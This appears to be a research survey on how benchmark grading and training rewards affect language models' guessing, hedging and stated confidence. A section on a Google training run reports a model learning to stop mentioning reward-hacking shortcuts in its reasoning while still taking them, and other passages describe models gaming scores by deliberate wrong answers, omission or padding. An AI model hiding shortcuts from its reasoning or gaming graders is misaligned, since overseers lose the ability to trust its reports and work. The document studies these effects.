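Benchmarks test finished models and don't train them, and OpenAI concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The claim is that they influence models through developers, who choose training data, methods and final models partly by benchmark scores. Kalai and colleagues show that accuracy would favour the wrong choice. They didn't show that any developer had made that choice because of accuracy scores, and their experiment didn't train a model.

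Right-or-wrong grades encourage guessing more directly as the reward in reinforcement learning than in a benchmark, because the reward adjusts the model's weights. If a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, a lucky guess makes the model more likely to guess again, while "I don't know" never earns anything. It is hard to say how much this contributes to guessing by current chatbots, because they also go through other training that may reward caution. Researchers could isolate the effect of an error penalty by training two copies of a model on the same questions, one with the penalty and one without.

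The incentive to guess can't be overwhelming, since developers release cautious models. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it was slightly less accurate on SimpleQA than its predecessor, and net scores on AA-Omniscience rose while most prominent benchmarks still gave no credit for abstaining.

Another objection is that a penalty helps only if the model has a usable estimate of its own confidence. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, a model that is 90% confident in its answers would average +0.6 per question if that confidence were accurate. If only 60% of the answers are right, it averages −0.6. Earlier tests found that pretrained models were often well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but instruction-tuned models were often less so.

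GPT-5-mini's results suggest that it was fairly good at identifying the SimpleQA questions it would get wrong. Without stated rules, it was right on 43% of the questions it answered. When prompted to guess, it answered another 62% of the questions and got only about 9% of those right. A model that abstained at random would have been equally accurate on both groups. But 43% is below the 50% needed to break even with a 1-point penalty for wrong answers, so GPT-5-mini should have abstained more often under that rule.

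The four larger models similarly abstained more as the stated threshold rose, with one exception, but not nearly enough. These tests can't distinguish a model that overestimates its chance of being right from one that estimates it well but fails to act on the estimate. The two-answer safeguard doesn't require a confidence figure, but it fails when the model makes the same mistake twice.

OpenAI argues that it can be easier for a model to recognise its limits than to answer correctly. A small model with no knowledge of Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model with some knowledge has to judge whether it has enough to answer. The argument is plausible for whole subjects, but less so for a half-remembered date.

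An open rubric may not measure what users need. People rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, and a model that abstains when a test states the penalties might still guess confidently when someone asks about a medicine without mentioning any. Guessing is welcome in other work, such as coding, where Artificial Analysis (2025) notes that an attempt that might not work can still be useful, presumably because the programmer can run it and see.

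### Guesses that sound like knowledge

Grading answers as right, wrong or "I don't know" leaves no category for "I think it was 1912, but check". Such a hedge could warn the user without withholding the answer, provided it appeared mainly on doubtful answers. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether models hedge mainly on doubtful answers without being prompted to. The researchers put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models from the Gemma, gpt-oss, Qwen and Nemotron families. Two of them each marked about half of the answers for correctness and hedging, with some overlap.

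Every question had a complete version and one that lacked a key detail. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" When the detail was missing, the models asked for it or declined to answer only 34% of the time. When they answered anyway, they were wrong 52% of the time, compared with 39% for the complete questions.

The models gave 75.3% of their wrong answers without a hedge, ranging from 61% for Gemma 4 to 83% for Nemotron 3 Super. They did hedge wrong answers more often than right ones (24.7% versus 11.1%). Hedged answers were therefore more likely to be wrong, at 64% compared with 40% for unhedged ones.

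Hedged wording is a weak signal of error. Sadi and colleagues measured it with AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has more uncertain wording than a randomly chosen right one, counting ties as half. The models' wording scored 0.56, on a scale where 1 is a perfect signal and 0.5 is no better than chance. By their figures, a reader who checked only the hedged answers would check about 17% of all answers and catch a quarter of the errors.

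To answer a question with missing details, such as "Of which tribe was this chief?", a model has to assume which chief is meant. Yet only 5.7% of answers to such questions mentioned the assumption or the missing context. Wrong answers to these questions contained hedges about as often as wrong answers to complete questions (27.3% against 22.3%, a difference that could be due to chance).

The setup may have reduced the number of hedges. The researchers asked for accurate and concise answers, and a hedge takes extra words. They also ran the reasoning models at their lowest reasoning setting and turned reasoning off in the Gemma models. The study doesn't test why the models answered as they did, so its results fit the argument about right-or-wrong grading as well as they fit the explanation that reward models give hedged answers lower scores.

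### When a penalty reaches the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of doubt or cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that penalised those signs by mistake. A penalty for shortcuts, meaning tricks that earn the reward without doing the task properly, also applied to the model's written reasoning.

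Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61% over the course of training, as measured by how often related terms appeared in the model's reasoning. But features of the solutions that usually indicate a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

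If the solution features are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, the penalty changed whether the model mentioned its shortcuts far more than how often it took them. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, there were 126 at the end. The number it mentioned openly fell only from about 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention rose from 11 to 46.

The run was small and didn't feed into any released model. Google also did a comparable run in which the penalty didn't apply to the reasoning, and the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. The penalty on the reasoning therefore probably caused the model to stop mentioning shortcuts in the first run. Google cites the case as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

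The run concerned cheating, not factual guesses, but a model could learn to hide doubt in the same way. If a grader marks down reasoning that contains "I'm not sure", the model can avoid the penalty by finding out the answer, abstaining or leaving out the phrase. Leaving it out is usually easiest, and the model then presents a guess as if it were sure.

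## Rewarding language models for honest confidence, 2024 to 2026

Grading answers only as right or wrong doesn't reward a model for expressing doubt. Developers can also have the model state its confidence as a number and grade that number, as Brier proposed for rain forecasts in 1950. But unlike a weather forecaster, who can't choose the weather, a language model picks an answer and then estimates its chance of being right, so a score that works for rain forecasts can reward the model for giving bad answers.

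### Paying for an answer and a number

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, developed a method called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons about a question, gives an answer, considers how it might be wrong, and then states a confidence q between 0 and 1. It earns

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first term pays for correctness, and the second is a Brier penalty on the stated confidence. At full confidence, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1. At zero confidence the reward is 0 either way, so a confidence of zero works much like "I don't know".

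If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

For any answer, the model's average reward is highest when its stated confidence, q, equals p, the probability that the answer is right. That reward is p², so an answer that is more likely to be right always scores higher. For example, an answer with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.36 on average if the model reports 60% confidence, and 0.20 if it reports 100%. An answer with a 30% chance would average 0.09 at best.

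This creates the same incentive, on a different scale, as grading with a random confidence threshold. Guessing an unknown birthday still scores higher than abstaining, but by less than a hundred-thousandth of a point.

Without the correctness term, a model could avoid the Brier penalty entirely by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, while a model that honestly reported 50% confidence would lose 0.25. Damani and colleagues warn that two earlier methods, which rewarded only calibration, have this weakness.

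If the log score replaces the Brier penalty, a model can again earn more by answering wrong on purpose, even with the correctness term. The expected reward for an honest report is then p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is −0.19 at p = 0.5, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence earns 0.

| Chance that the answer is right | Brier penalty alone | Correctness minus Brier penalty | Correctness plus log score |
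|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (deliberately wrong) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | −0.19 | 0.06 | −0.31 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 75% | −0.19 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

With the log score, a model gets a higher expected reward by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. A larger bonus for correctness lowers that threshold but can't eliminate it, because the log score's penalties have no upper bound. Damani and colleagues show that any bounded proper score removes this incentive if the bonus is large enough.

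### Accuracy and calibration after training

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where each answer requires combining facts from two of the supplied paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. For comparison, they trained the same model with a reward for correctness alone, and trained a separate model to estimate the confidence of that model's answers.

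The calibration error in the table is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points. The other tasks are six sets of questions on general knowledge, science, maths and common sense.

| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
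| Correctness reward, separate confidence model | 63.0% | 7 | 53.9% | 24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |

The model trained for correctness got 37% of the HotpotQA questions wrong and had a calibration error of 37 points. On the other tasks, it got 46% wrong and had a calibration error of 46 points. Matching figures are expected of a model that reports near-certainty in every answer. RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy, but its confidence was still poorly calibrated on unfamiliar tasks.

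Good calibration on the training task does not require a model to tell right answers from wrong ones. A model that assigned 62% confidence to every answer would be almost perfectly calibrated there, just like a forecaster who always gives the climatological chance of rain. Its Brier score would be 0.235, compared with 0.21 for RLCR and 0.37 for the model trained only for correctness. Most of RLCR's gain therefore came from getting the overall level of confidence right, and less from separating right answers from wrong ones. RLCR did learn some of this separation: on the unfamiliar tasks, a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for the correctness-trained model.

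The results in mathematics were more mixed. Training with RLCR on maths problems cut the calibration error from 26 to 10 points and left accuracy almost unchanged, at 72.7%. The separate confidence model also reached 10 points and was better at identifying wrong answers. On other tasks, RLCR had roughly half the calibration error of correctness training, but its accuracy was 1.6 points lower. A version first trained on 500 written examples of uncertainty analysis was even better calibrated, but its accuracy on other tasks fell from 47.8% before any training to 43.8%.

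Most of RLCR's improvement in calibration came from the new reward rather than from the prompt, which also asked the model to analyse its uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues gave the correctness-trained model the same instructions, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 37 to 34 points. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its error rose only from 3 to 9 points, and it used fewer than half as many tokens.

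### Training the confidence number directly

Ordinary next-word training handles stated confidence badly because it treats the confidence as text. A model might get two thirds of a group of questions right without being able to tell which ones. If developers trained it to write "100%" after right answers and "0%" after wrong ones, it would get the best log score by writing "100%" two thirds of the time and "0%" the rest. The average would match the model's accuracy, but each number would mislead the reader.

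Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, replace this with a loss that depends on how far each number is from the outcome. After the model has answered, the training program reads off the probability wᵢ that the model gives to writing each whole percentage i from 0 to 100. The loss is

Σ wᵢ (c − i/100)²

This is the expected Brier penalty for a percentage drawn from the model's own probabilities. Spreading probability over several percentages adds their variance to the loss, so the model minimizes the loss by writing "67%" every time. The loss adjusts the confidence without rewarding any choice of answer, so it doesn't need RLCR's correctness term.

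The researchers trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on HotpotQA and tested them on that dataset and four others. The average calibration error fell from 28 to 11 points for Llama, from 44 to 19 for Ministral and from 38 to 29 for Qwen. Qwen's error on HotpotQA itself was still 42 points, compared with 4 for Llama. All three models had the same loss and the same optimum, so a proper score doesn't ensure that training gets close to the optimum. When the researchers asked for "high", "medium" or "low" confidence instead of a percentage, the trained models still separated right answers from wrong ones better than models trained with two earlier methods.

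### Correctness minus the stated probability

Models that choose from a fixed list of options, such as which office should handle a letter, already have a probability for each option. In October 2026, Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, set out why a very simple reward can make those probabilities honest. The program draws an option a according to the model's probabilities and pays

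rₐ = cₐ − pₐ

where pₐ is the probability the model gave that option and cₐ is 1 if it was right.

Suppose the first of two options is right 80% of the time and the model gives it a probability of 60%. Sampling the first option earns an average reward of 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20, and sampling the second earns 0.20 − 0.40 = −0.20. Training therefore shifts probability to the first option until it has 80%, where both average rewards are zero. With an ordinary reward of 1 or 0, the first option would still earn more at that point, and the model would keep moving towards 100%.

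Written out for all the options, the expected training step is

Σ pₐ(cₐ − pₐ) ∇log pₐ = −½ ∇ Σ(pₐ − cₐ)²

Here ∇ is the gradient, the direction of change in the model's weights that raises a quantity fastest. The right-hand side is a step down half the gradient of the Brier score.

The reward alone does not favor honesty. In the example, the honest model receives an average reward of zero, while one that stayed at 65% would receive 0.045. Training produces honest probabilities only because it treats the pₐ inside the reward as a fixed number when calculating the gradient. An algorithm that accounted for how the model's own probabilities affect the reward would train the model to be underconfident.

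Antunes and colleagues recommend this reward when the only feedback is the outcome of the option the program tried. For example, sending a letter to one office shows whether that office was right, but not which other office would have been. If the right answer is known, training directly on a proper score leads to the same optimum without the noise of random draws. Antunes and colleagues do this in their own system.

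*SanSi* (2026), which describes another model for choosing among options, compared the reward with supervised training in three pairs of runs. Calibration error was lower with the reward in all three pairs (6 to 9 points, against 8 to 10 with supervised training), and accuracy differed by less than a point. In *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback* (2026), the ordinary reward and the adjusted one reached 62.3% and 62.4% accuracy on one set of questions, so accuracy alone would not show which kind of reward a developer had used.

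### Scoring a text by what its readers conclude

People mostly encounter a model's uncertainty in sentences, which have no single number to put into a Brier score. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) solved this by scoring the reader's forecast instead. They call a text linguistically calibrated if its readers can make calibrated forecasts from it.

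Training starts with a question that has a known answer. A language model turns the question into an open request, such as "Write a paragraph about…", and the model in training writes the paragraph. A simulated reader then sees the original question and the paragraph and assigns a probability to each possible answer. The reward for the model in training is the logarithm of the probability the reader assigned to the true answer.

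The three-town storm shows what this rewards. If a paragraph gives the honest chances of 40%, 35% and 25% and the reader adopts them, the expected log score is 1.08, where lower is better. A flat statement that the storm will hit A, which leaves the reader with 90% on A and 5% on each other town, scores 1.84. A vague paragraph that leaves the reader with one third on each town scores 1.10, only slightly worse than the honest one, because the forecaster's own chances are close to one third each.

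The writer can't exploit the log score here, because the score depends on the probability the reader gives to the true answer, and a deliberately wrong paragraph would make the reader's forecast worse. A model that forecasts its own correctness, by contrast, can score well by answering wrongly on purpose and predicting that it is wrong.

A model that never expresses doubt would have trouble learning to do so from these rewards alone, so Band and colleagues first taught it to state its confidence. They sampled many paragraphs on each topic and had another language model summarise them, turning the frequency of each claim into a statement of confidence. If 90% of the samples gave one answer and 5% gave another, the summary would include both with matching confidence, in words or percentages. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on these summaries and then on the readers' forecasts.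 In tests with human and simulated readers, it was much better calibrated than models trained for factual accuracy, and about as accurate. Calibration also improved on scientific questions and biographies, which the training hadn't covered.

"Probably" may mean 60% to one reader and 85% to another. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, therefore describe each hedge by the distribution of confidence levels that readers perceive in it. They collected hedging phrases, inserted them into statements that nobody could check, and had several language models rate how confident each statement sounded. For a new answer, their system estimates the perceived confidence, corrects it using past right and wrong answers, finds phrases that convey the corrected level, and has a language model rewrite the answer with them. This cut calibration error by up to 58%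 on the three question sets they tried. The ratings came from language models, so the phrases might convey something different to people.

Yeh and colleagues also propose a measure called faithfulness divergence, which is lower when the outcome is less surprising to someone who took the wording at face value. It would make a poor training reward, because minimizing it would encourage overly cautious and ambiguous wording. If readers agree closely that a phrase means confidence m, the measure approaches (1 − m)/(2m) for a right answer and m/(2(1 − m)) for a wrong one. For answers that are right 80% of the time, its expected value is then lowest when readers take the wording to mean 67% confidence, the same excess of caution as under a cubed penalty. The measure is also lower for phrases whose meaning readers disagree about, whether the answer is right or wrong.

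### Training models to forecast events

Questions about future events let researchers train and test a model on answers that it can't have memorised. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) gave a 14-billion-parameter model 10,000 yes-or-no questions from the betting site Polymarket, each with news headlines from before a chosen date. The model stated a probability for each, and its reward was the negative Brier score. It saw the questions once, in date order, because repeating them would have let it learn the outcomes.

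The Brier score is strictly proper, but the standard training algorithm, GRPO, distorted its incentives. GRPO generates several forecasts for each question, then adjusts each forecast's reward by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening and the two forecasts are 90% and 100%. If the event happens, the 100% forecast scores better by 0.01. If it doesn't, the 90% forecast scores better by 0.19. Weighted by their probabilities, these margins are 0.009 and 0.019, so the honest forecast has the better expected score. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the two margins equal, which favors the 100% forecast because it scores better nine times out of ten. Skill scores that divide by each day's reference penalty have a similar flaw.

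With the division, 39.3% of the trained model's forecasts were within 10 percentage points of 0% or 100%, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. Without the division, the share was 7.9%, but some answers contained gibberish or switched between English and Chinese. With penalties for these faults and 100,000 more questions generated by computer, the share was 13.1%.

Turtel and colleagues tested their models on 1,265 later questions. Their most accurate entry combined seven forecasts from a model trained with a different algorithm that also avoids the division.

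| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 8.9 |
| Trained model, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 6.2 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 9.3 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 4.3 |

A model that forecast 50% for everything would have scored 0.25, so that didn't happen. A milder pull towards the middle is harder to rule out, because calibration error is the same for a forecast that is 10 points too timid as for one that is 10 points too bold. Moving towards the base rate isn't necessarily a fault either, since the base rate is the honest forecast for a model with no useful evidence. A test for excessive caution would check whether events given a 70% chance happen more often than that, and events given a 30% chance less often.

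A single outcome is also a noisy training signal. The chance of rolling a six is one in six, but whenever a six comes up, a forecast of 100% gets the highest reward. Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, tested how much this noise matters by turning the answers to school maths problems into probabilities and replacing each with a random yes or no. In one run the model learned almost as well as from the exact answers, but in another, with different random draws, it learned little more than the required format.

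Levy therefore used market prices in place of outcomes, with a log score as the reward. After training on Polymarket's 512 most heavily traded questions, a model with 1.5 billion parameters came closer to the market's probabilities than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. But the test used the same kind of target as the training, so it shows that the model learned to imitate the market. A model trained this way also learns the market's errors. Turtel and colleagues' results suggest that learning from real outcomes can work if there are enough questions to average out the luck.

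Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, obtained a larger supply of questions by generating them automatically from daily news. The questions had open answers, such as a name, rather than just yes or no. Training on them improved the accuracy, calibration and consistency of an 8-billion-parameter model until it matched much larger commercial ones. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) recommends comparing training on a proper score with correcting an existing model's probabilities afterwards, using equal data and computing power, which would help readers judge such gains.

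### How the machines compare with skilled forecasters

The best AI forecasters are now about as good as very good human ones. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, far too little to distinguish from luck. In the second quarter of 2025, they had won by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

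The other main comparison is ForecastBench, whose human baseline comes from "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the superforecasters had last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation. The Institute acknowledges this. The Metaculus contest did not need such an extrapolation, because people and bots competed in the same season, and its result was also nearly even.

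Systems that match human forecasters may still add little to the information in market prices. ForecastBench supplies the current prediction market price for some of its questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that among the forecasters with enough resolved questions, 442 had scored worse than the price they were given and none, including the superforecasters, had reliably beaten it.

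These successes provide little evidence about the effects of training on proper scores. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an AI forecaster is usually a general model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a program that guides it through a long research process. Much of the progress could come from better search and from combining several models. By November, Alexander (2026) estimated in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general models without such programs were only about six months behind the specialised systems.

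### Unprompted doubts and long answers

RLCR and ConfTuner score the confidence a model states when prompted for one. They don't score whether an ordinary answer, such as the date of a treaty, should include "I think". A model could learn to put 55% in the confidence field and still state the same date without a hedge in conversation. The test with "high", "medium" and "low" doesn't address this, because the model was still prompted for a confidence. Linguistic calibration comes closer to addressing it, since the model has to decide where in a paragraph to express doubt. Even then, later preference training could remove the hedges if raters give hedged answers lower ratings.

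Long answers also contain more claims than these methods grade. RLCR produces a single confidence score for the final answer, so someone reading a medical summary can't tell from the score which sentence is doubtful. In Band and colleagues' method, a reader forecasts the answer to one question about each paragraph, so a mistake that doesn't affect that forecast doesn't reduce the writer's reward.

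Giving every claim its own confidence would help, but would still leave out how the claims depend on each other, as point-by-point scoring did with the two towns on one river. Suppose a biography contains five dates, each with an 80% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is 33%. If the dates are all right when the model has the right person and all wrong otherwise, the chance is 80%. Scoring each date separately with the Brier score would give the same expected score in both cases.

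## Factuality scores and vague answers, 2021 to 2026

When part of an answer is uncertain, a language model can state its confidence or leave that part out. An answer with few claims contains few errors, so a score that counts only errors favours it. Squared error similarly favours a map that forecasts no rain over one that puts a full-strength storm over the wrong town.

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests models on 817 questions written to elicit popular misconceptions. It counts an answer as truthful if the answer asserts nothing false, so a model that replies "No comment" to every question would get a perfect score for truthfulness. The benchmark therefore also scores whether each answer is informative, meaning that it could reduce the questioner's uncertainty.

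The best model, a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, gave true answers to 58% of the questions. Only 21% of its answers were both true and informative, so 37% were true but uninformative. For a person with internet access, 94% of answers were true and 87% were both true and informative. Changing GPT-3's prompt greatly affected how often its answers were true, but not how often they were both true and informative. A more cautious prompt therefore seems to have replaced errors with uninformative answers, without bringing out more knowledge.

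Smaller models were generally more truthful than larger ones, and their advantage may also have come partly from empty answers. When Lin and colleagues asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model's answer was "You smash a mirror." The largest model's answer was that you would have seven years of bad luck. The rater instructions in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) use the same question. They class the bad-luck answer as informative but not truthful, and "I have no comment" as truthful but not informative.

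### Checking an answer claim by claim

Longer answers, such as biographies, usually mix true and false statements. Scoring systems such as FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore therefore use a language model to split an answer into separate claims and check each one against evidence, such as web search results. If an answer contains T claims and the evidence supports S of them, then

precision = S / T

recall = min(S / K, 1)

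where K is the number of supported claims that earns full marks for recall. *VERISCORE* (2024) combines the two with a formula from SAFE:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a full answer has five facts, so K is 5. A model's answers for three of them are certain to be right, and its guess at each of the other two has a chance p of being right. It can give only the three certain facts or add both guesses.

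| Answer | Expected precision | Expected recall | Expected F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three sure facts only | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| With two guesses, p = 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| With two guesses, p = 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

If only precision counts, the model gets a higher expected score by leaving out the two doubtful facts, unless its guesses are certain to be right. It also gains nothing by stating the second and third facts it is sure of, since a single true claim already scores 1.0. Under F1, if each guess has probability p of being right, the expected score with both guesses is (3 + 2p)/5. This is higher than the 0.75 it would get by leaving them out when p is above 0.375.

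This threshold follows from a general rule. While S is no larger than K, F1 simplifies to 2S/(T + K), and adding a claim raises the expected score if

p > S / (T + K)

The right-hand side is half the current F1, so the threshold can never exceed 50%, and it is lowest for models that can state the fewest facts correctly. A model that can state only one of the five facts with confidence has an F1 of 0.33, so adding any guess with more than a 17% chance of being right raises its expected score. Once an answer has K supported claims, recall can't rise, and adding a doubtful claim can only lower the score. For the model that can state three facts, F1 sets the same threshold for guessing as right-or-wrong grading with a penalty of 0.6 points per error.

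If both guesses are wrong, precision, recall and F1 are all 0.60. Omitting the two facts lowers only recall, while getting them wrong lowers recall by the same amount and also lowers precision. A forecast that misplaces a storm incurs a similar double penalty. Claim-level scores also don't measure the size of an error, so a date off by one year counts as much against the answer as one off by a century.

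Unlike a smoothed rainfall map, however, the three-fact answer is entirely true. Its blandness comes from leaving things out, not from averaging.

### What training on factuality removes

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write more accurate long answers. They had it write ten answers to each of 3,000 prompts, then fine-tuned it on the answer with the highest precision for each prompt. Averaged over six benchmarks, precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5. When they tried preference training, they paired only answers of similar length, because the more factual answer tends to be shorter and a model can learn to write short answers instead of accurate ones.

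They then used reinforcement learning with three rewards:

reward = S/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + S) + μJ

The first term is nearly precision, and the second rewards detail. J is 1 if a language model acting as judge chooses the answer over the starting model's, and 0 otherwise. λ and μ are the weights on detail and on J. The win rate in the table is how often a different judge chose the trained model's answers over the starting model's.

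| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and judge | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Surprisingly, training on the precision term alone made answers more detailed. The 1 in its denominator probably helps explain this. One true claim scores 0.50 and fifty score 0.98, so the term rises with length even when every claim is true, unlike true precision. In the five-fact example, the three sure facts score 0.75, and adding a guess raises the expected score if the guess has more than a 75% chance of being right.

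The extra detail wasn't always useful. In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked a model who Leon Wildes is. It replied that he is an immigration attorney, said details of his work weren't readily available, and continued with many correct facts about immigration law. Such an answer is precise and detailed but contains almost nothing about Wildes. Rewarding detail produced more of these loosely related facts, while the judge's reward brought the win rate back above 50%. No people rated the answers, so the win rates show only which answers a language model chose.

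Gains from factuality training haven't held up well elsewhere. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the results of five methods, including the one by Chen and colleagues, and couldn't fully reproduce any of them. They also trained the same Llama model with each method and compared the results on four sets of questions. The only significant improvements were a small one for Chen and colleagues' method and a misleading one for a method called FAITH.

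After FAITH training, the average biography contained 0.6 claims. Excluding irrelevant claims, Amatya and colleagues found that training raised precision from 28% to 37% but lowered F1 from 0.325 to 0.036. Precision was not the only cause of this drop. FAITH's training examples were short answers to quiz-like questions, and its reward accepted any answer that appeared within the reference answer. Both pushed the model toward one-word replies.

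The reproduction of Chen and colleagues' method showed a milder trade-off. In biographies, precision rose from 35.8% to 36.9%, while supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9. The reproduction used only a tenth of the original training steps, so it doesn't refute the larger gains in the first study.

Amatya and colleagues also looked for filler, meaning claims that are true but don't address the prompt. It appeared in roughly two fifths of the long answers from every method that wrote at length, and the reward from Chen and colleagues increased with the amount of filler. But the untrained model wrote filler too. Removing irrelevant claims lowered its precision on biographies by 7 points, compared with 4 points for the model trained with that reward. On a broader set of instructions, the untrained model's precision fell by 13 points and the trained model's by 15. The reward doesn't discourage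 filler, but these figures don't show that it caused much of it.

Some of the pressure to omit details comes from errors in the checking. When Amatya and colleagues compared VeriScore's verdicts with those of two human annotators, the verdicts were correct for 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A true but obscure detail can count as an error because the search finds no support for it, so training a model on these verdicts can reward it for leaving such details out.

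VeriScore's measure of recall is also crude. It sets K to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models under test, so any K supported claims earn full recall, whether or not they are the important ones. Changing the models in the comparison changed F1 by more than 0.1 for identical answers. *Beyond Precision* (2026) instead extracts facts from documents about the question and measures how many of them the answer covers. By this measure, general facts about immigration law would add little to the score of an answer about Leon Wildes.

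Developers can also let the user choose the trade-off between correctness and detail. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) trains a model to follow instructions that specify what share of its facts must be correct. Each training example leaves out only as much low-confidence material as needed to reach its target, so the model learns to drop the least certain details first. When the instruction required every fact to be correct, 23.6% of the model's answers contained only verified facts, while the comparison methods produced no such answers.

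### Captions that hedge their bets

A model captioning an image can also avoid errors by listing alternatives. If it isn't sure of a coat's colour, it can write "a red or brown coat", which sounds like a description and is hard to mark as false.

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) studies rewards for long image captions. When a judge model gave each caption a single score from 0 to 10, training quickly reduced false claims, but the captions became much shorter and omitted more. The judge's instructions called for good coverage of the image but a heavier penalty for hallucination than for omission, so the increase in omissions isn't surprising. On a separate benchmark, the score for stating the number of objects fell from 44.1 to 31.1 in the version where the judge saw no reference caption.

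Under the proposed remedy, the judge lists the differences between the model's caption and a reference caption, checks each one against the image, and grades every error by severity. False claims count as the most serious errors, followed by omissions and then faults of style. Captions averaged 2.18 false claims and 0.49 missing facts when all errors had equal weight, and 1.32 false claims and 0.92 missing facts when serious errors had more weight. Captions with fewer false claims still omitted more facts, but developers can see this trade-off and choose a balance.

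The judge treats "A or B" as an error when the image clearly shows which is right, and accepts it when the image is ambiguous. A second safeguard multiplies the reward by

exp(−0.1 × max(0, n − f))

where n is the number of hedging phrases in the caption and f is a free allowance of one for every 90 words. A caption of 270 words can contain three hedges at no cost, while eight hedges would reduce its reward by 39%. This penalty cut hedging from 1.75 to 0.89 phrases per 100 words. False claims and omissions hardly changed, so most of the hedges it removed don't seem to have been protecting the captions from errors.

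However, the safeguard counts phrases such as "possibly" and "approximately" regardless of what the image shows. Once an answer exceeds the allowance, the safeguard penalises an honest hedge about a blurred photograph as much as an evasive one. The judge's rule is flawed in a less obvious way, because it depends on what is clear to the judge. If the model's vision is worse than the judge's, "red or brown" may accurately describe what the model can detect. Marking that as an error pushes the model to guess a colour, as right-or-wrong grading would.

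### Rubrics and padding

Rubric-based training often has the opposite fault. A rubric lists criteria for a good answer, and the model earns points for each one it meets. If a rubric gave one point for each of the five facts and deducted nothing for errors, the model would gain by guessing at both doubtful facts, however small its chance of being right. It could also add any amount of irrelevant text without losing points.

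*Eat Your Precision* (2026) describes this kind of reward as recall without precision and adds a second objective that requires each part of an answer to be both necessary and factually correct. The combination balanced recall with overall quality better than other rubric-based methods did. Ordinary claim-level precision gives full credit for true but irrelevant facts, and requiring each part to be necessary addresses this problem.

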